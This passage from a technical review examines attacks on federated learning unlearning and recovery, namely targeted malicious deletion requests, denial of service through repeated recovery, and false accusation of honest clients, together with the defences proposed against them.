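*FedMUA* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that targets one person rather than every input containing a trigger. In its example, a group of banks trains a shared credit model, and one bank sends misleading deletion requests so that the model gives a low rating to another bank's creditworthy customer.

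The experiments used 10 or 20 clients, two of them malicious, and the harmful requests covered 0.3% of the data. On average, the attack changed the prediction for 89% of the chosen targets with IID data and about 68% with non-IID data. The attack worked against both FedEraser and KNOT, and the median, trimmed mean and Krum gave little protection. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the operator would probably learn about the problem only if the customer complained.

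Chen and colleagues noticed that malicious clients sent much larger updates than honest ones in the first rounds after a request. Their defence identifies and shrinks these updates. This should help against the attack they studied, but it can't stop harmful updates of ordinary size.

### Triggering recovery repeatedly

An attacker may only want to keep the server busy. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* lists wasting honest clients' computation as a possible aim of attackers, and *FedUP* warns that attackers could cause a denial of service by repeatedly triggering unlearning. Each detection would force another recovery, so training might never finish.

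Suppose that the server detects one attacker every 100 rounds during a run of 2,000, and that each recovery rebuilds the model up to the current round. The following client work would come on top of the original training:

| When the server recovers | Retraining rounds | FedRecover's exact rounds |
|---|---|---|
| After every detection | 21,000 | 2,540 |
| Every 500 rounds | 5,000 | 588 |
| Once, after round 2,000 | 2,000 | 222 |

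If the server recovers by retraining, 20 attackers who reveal themselves one at a time would cause more than ten times as much work as 20 whom the server catches together at the end. FedRecover would take much less work than retraining, but its clients would still do more than in the original training.

*FedUP* proposes a rate limit under which the server waits a minimum number of rounds, such as ten, after each recovery before starting another. The server then handles all detections from that period together. In FedUP's experiments, recoveries took one to five rounds, including those that removed an honest client by mistake, so with a ten-round limit they would take up at most about half of training.

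The limit should cap the amount of recovery work, but *FedUP* gives only a one-line argument that it resists denial of service and doesn't test this. It also doesn't specify what happens to a detected client during the wait. Letting the client continue would allow up to ten more rounds of poisoning, so the server should exclude it immediately and postpone only the repair. But FedUP finds the weights to prune by comparing models from the last round, so the server would have to save the excluded client's final model and honest models from the same round.

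An attacker loses one client each time it triggers recovery. This should discourage a hospital, which can be caught only once, but not someone who can create thousands of fake accounts. Cao and colleagues note that servers can use IP addresses, network behaviour and links between users to look for fake clients. Unlike a rate limit, such checks could make new accounts harder to obtain.

### False accusation

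Attackers can also try to make the server remove honest clients. *EIFFeL* (2021), a protocol that checks updates while keeping them private, lists this as an attacker's goal. Its clients help verify one another's updates, so a malicious client might try to make an honest one fail the check. The protocol therefore has to work even when some verifiers lie.

A detector that compares clients with one another has a similar weakness, because attackers can influence what looks normal. FLDetector failed against ALIE by flagging every honest client and no attackers, which had the same effect as a successful false accusation. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* also criticises existing defences for assuming that attackers don't work together.

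Removing a single honest client may do little lasting harm. *FedUP* tested this by pruning one honest client's contribution from models with 10 or 20 clients. Accuracy returned to within two points of its earlier level after two to five rounds. On the removed client's own data, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points but stayed higher than on the test set.

Several false accusations would be more serious, because FedUP assumes an honest majority. In the smaller test, four of the ten clients were malicious, so removing one honest client left five honest clients and four attackers. Removing another would have left four of each. The test was deliberately limited to one removal, so it doesn't show what happens when attackers get several honest clients removed.

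A server could guard against this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of exclusions grows, particularly if the accusations come from other clients. Stored history also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the server has kept an accused client's updates, it can recheck them with another detector and run FedRecover with that client included. Without that history, a client wrongly removed by retraining or pruning would have to train again to restore its contribution.
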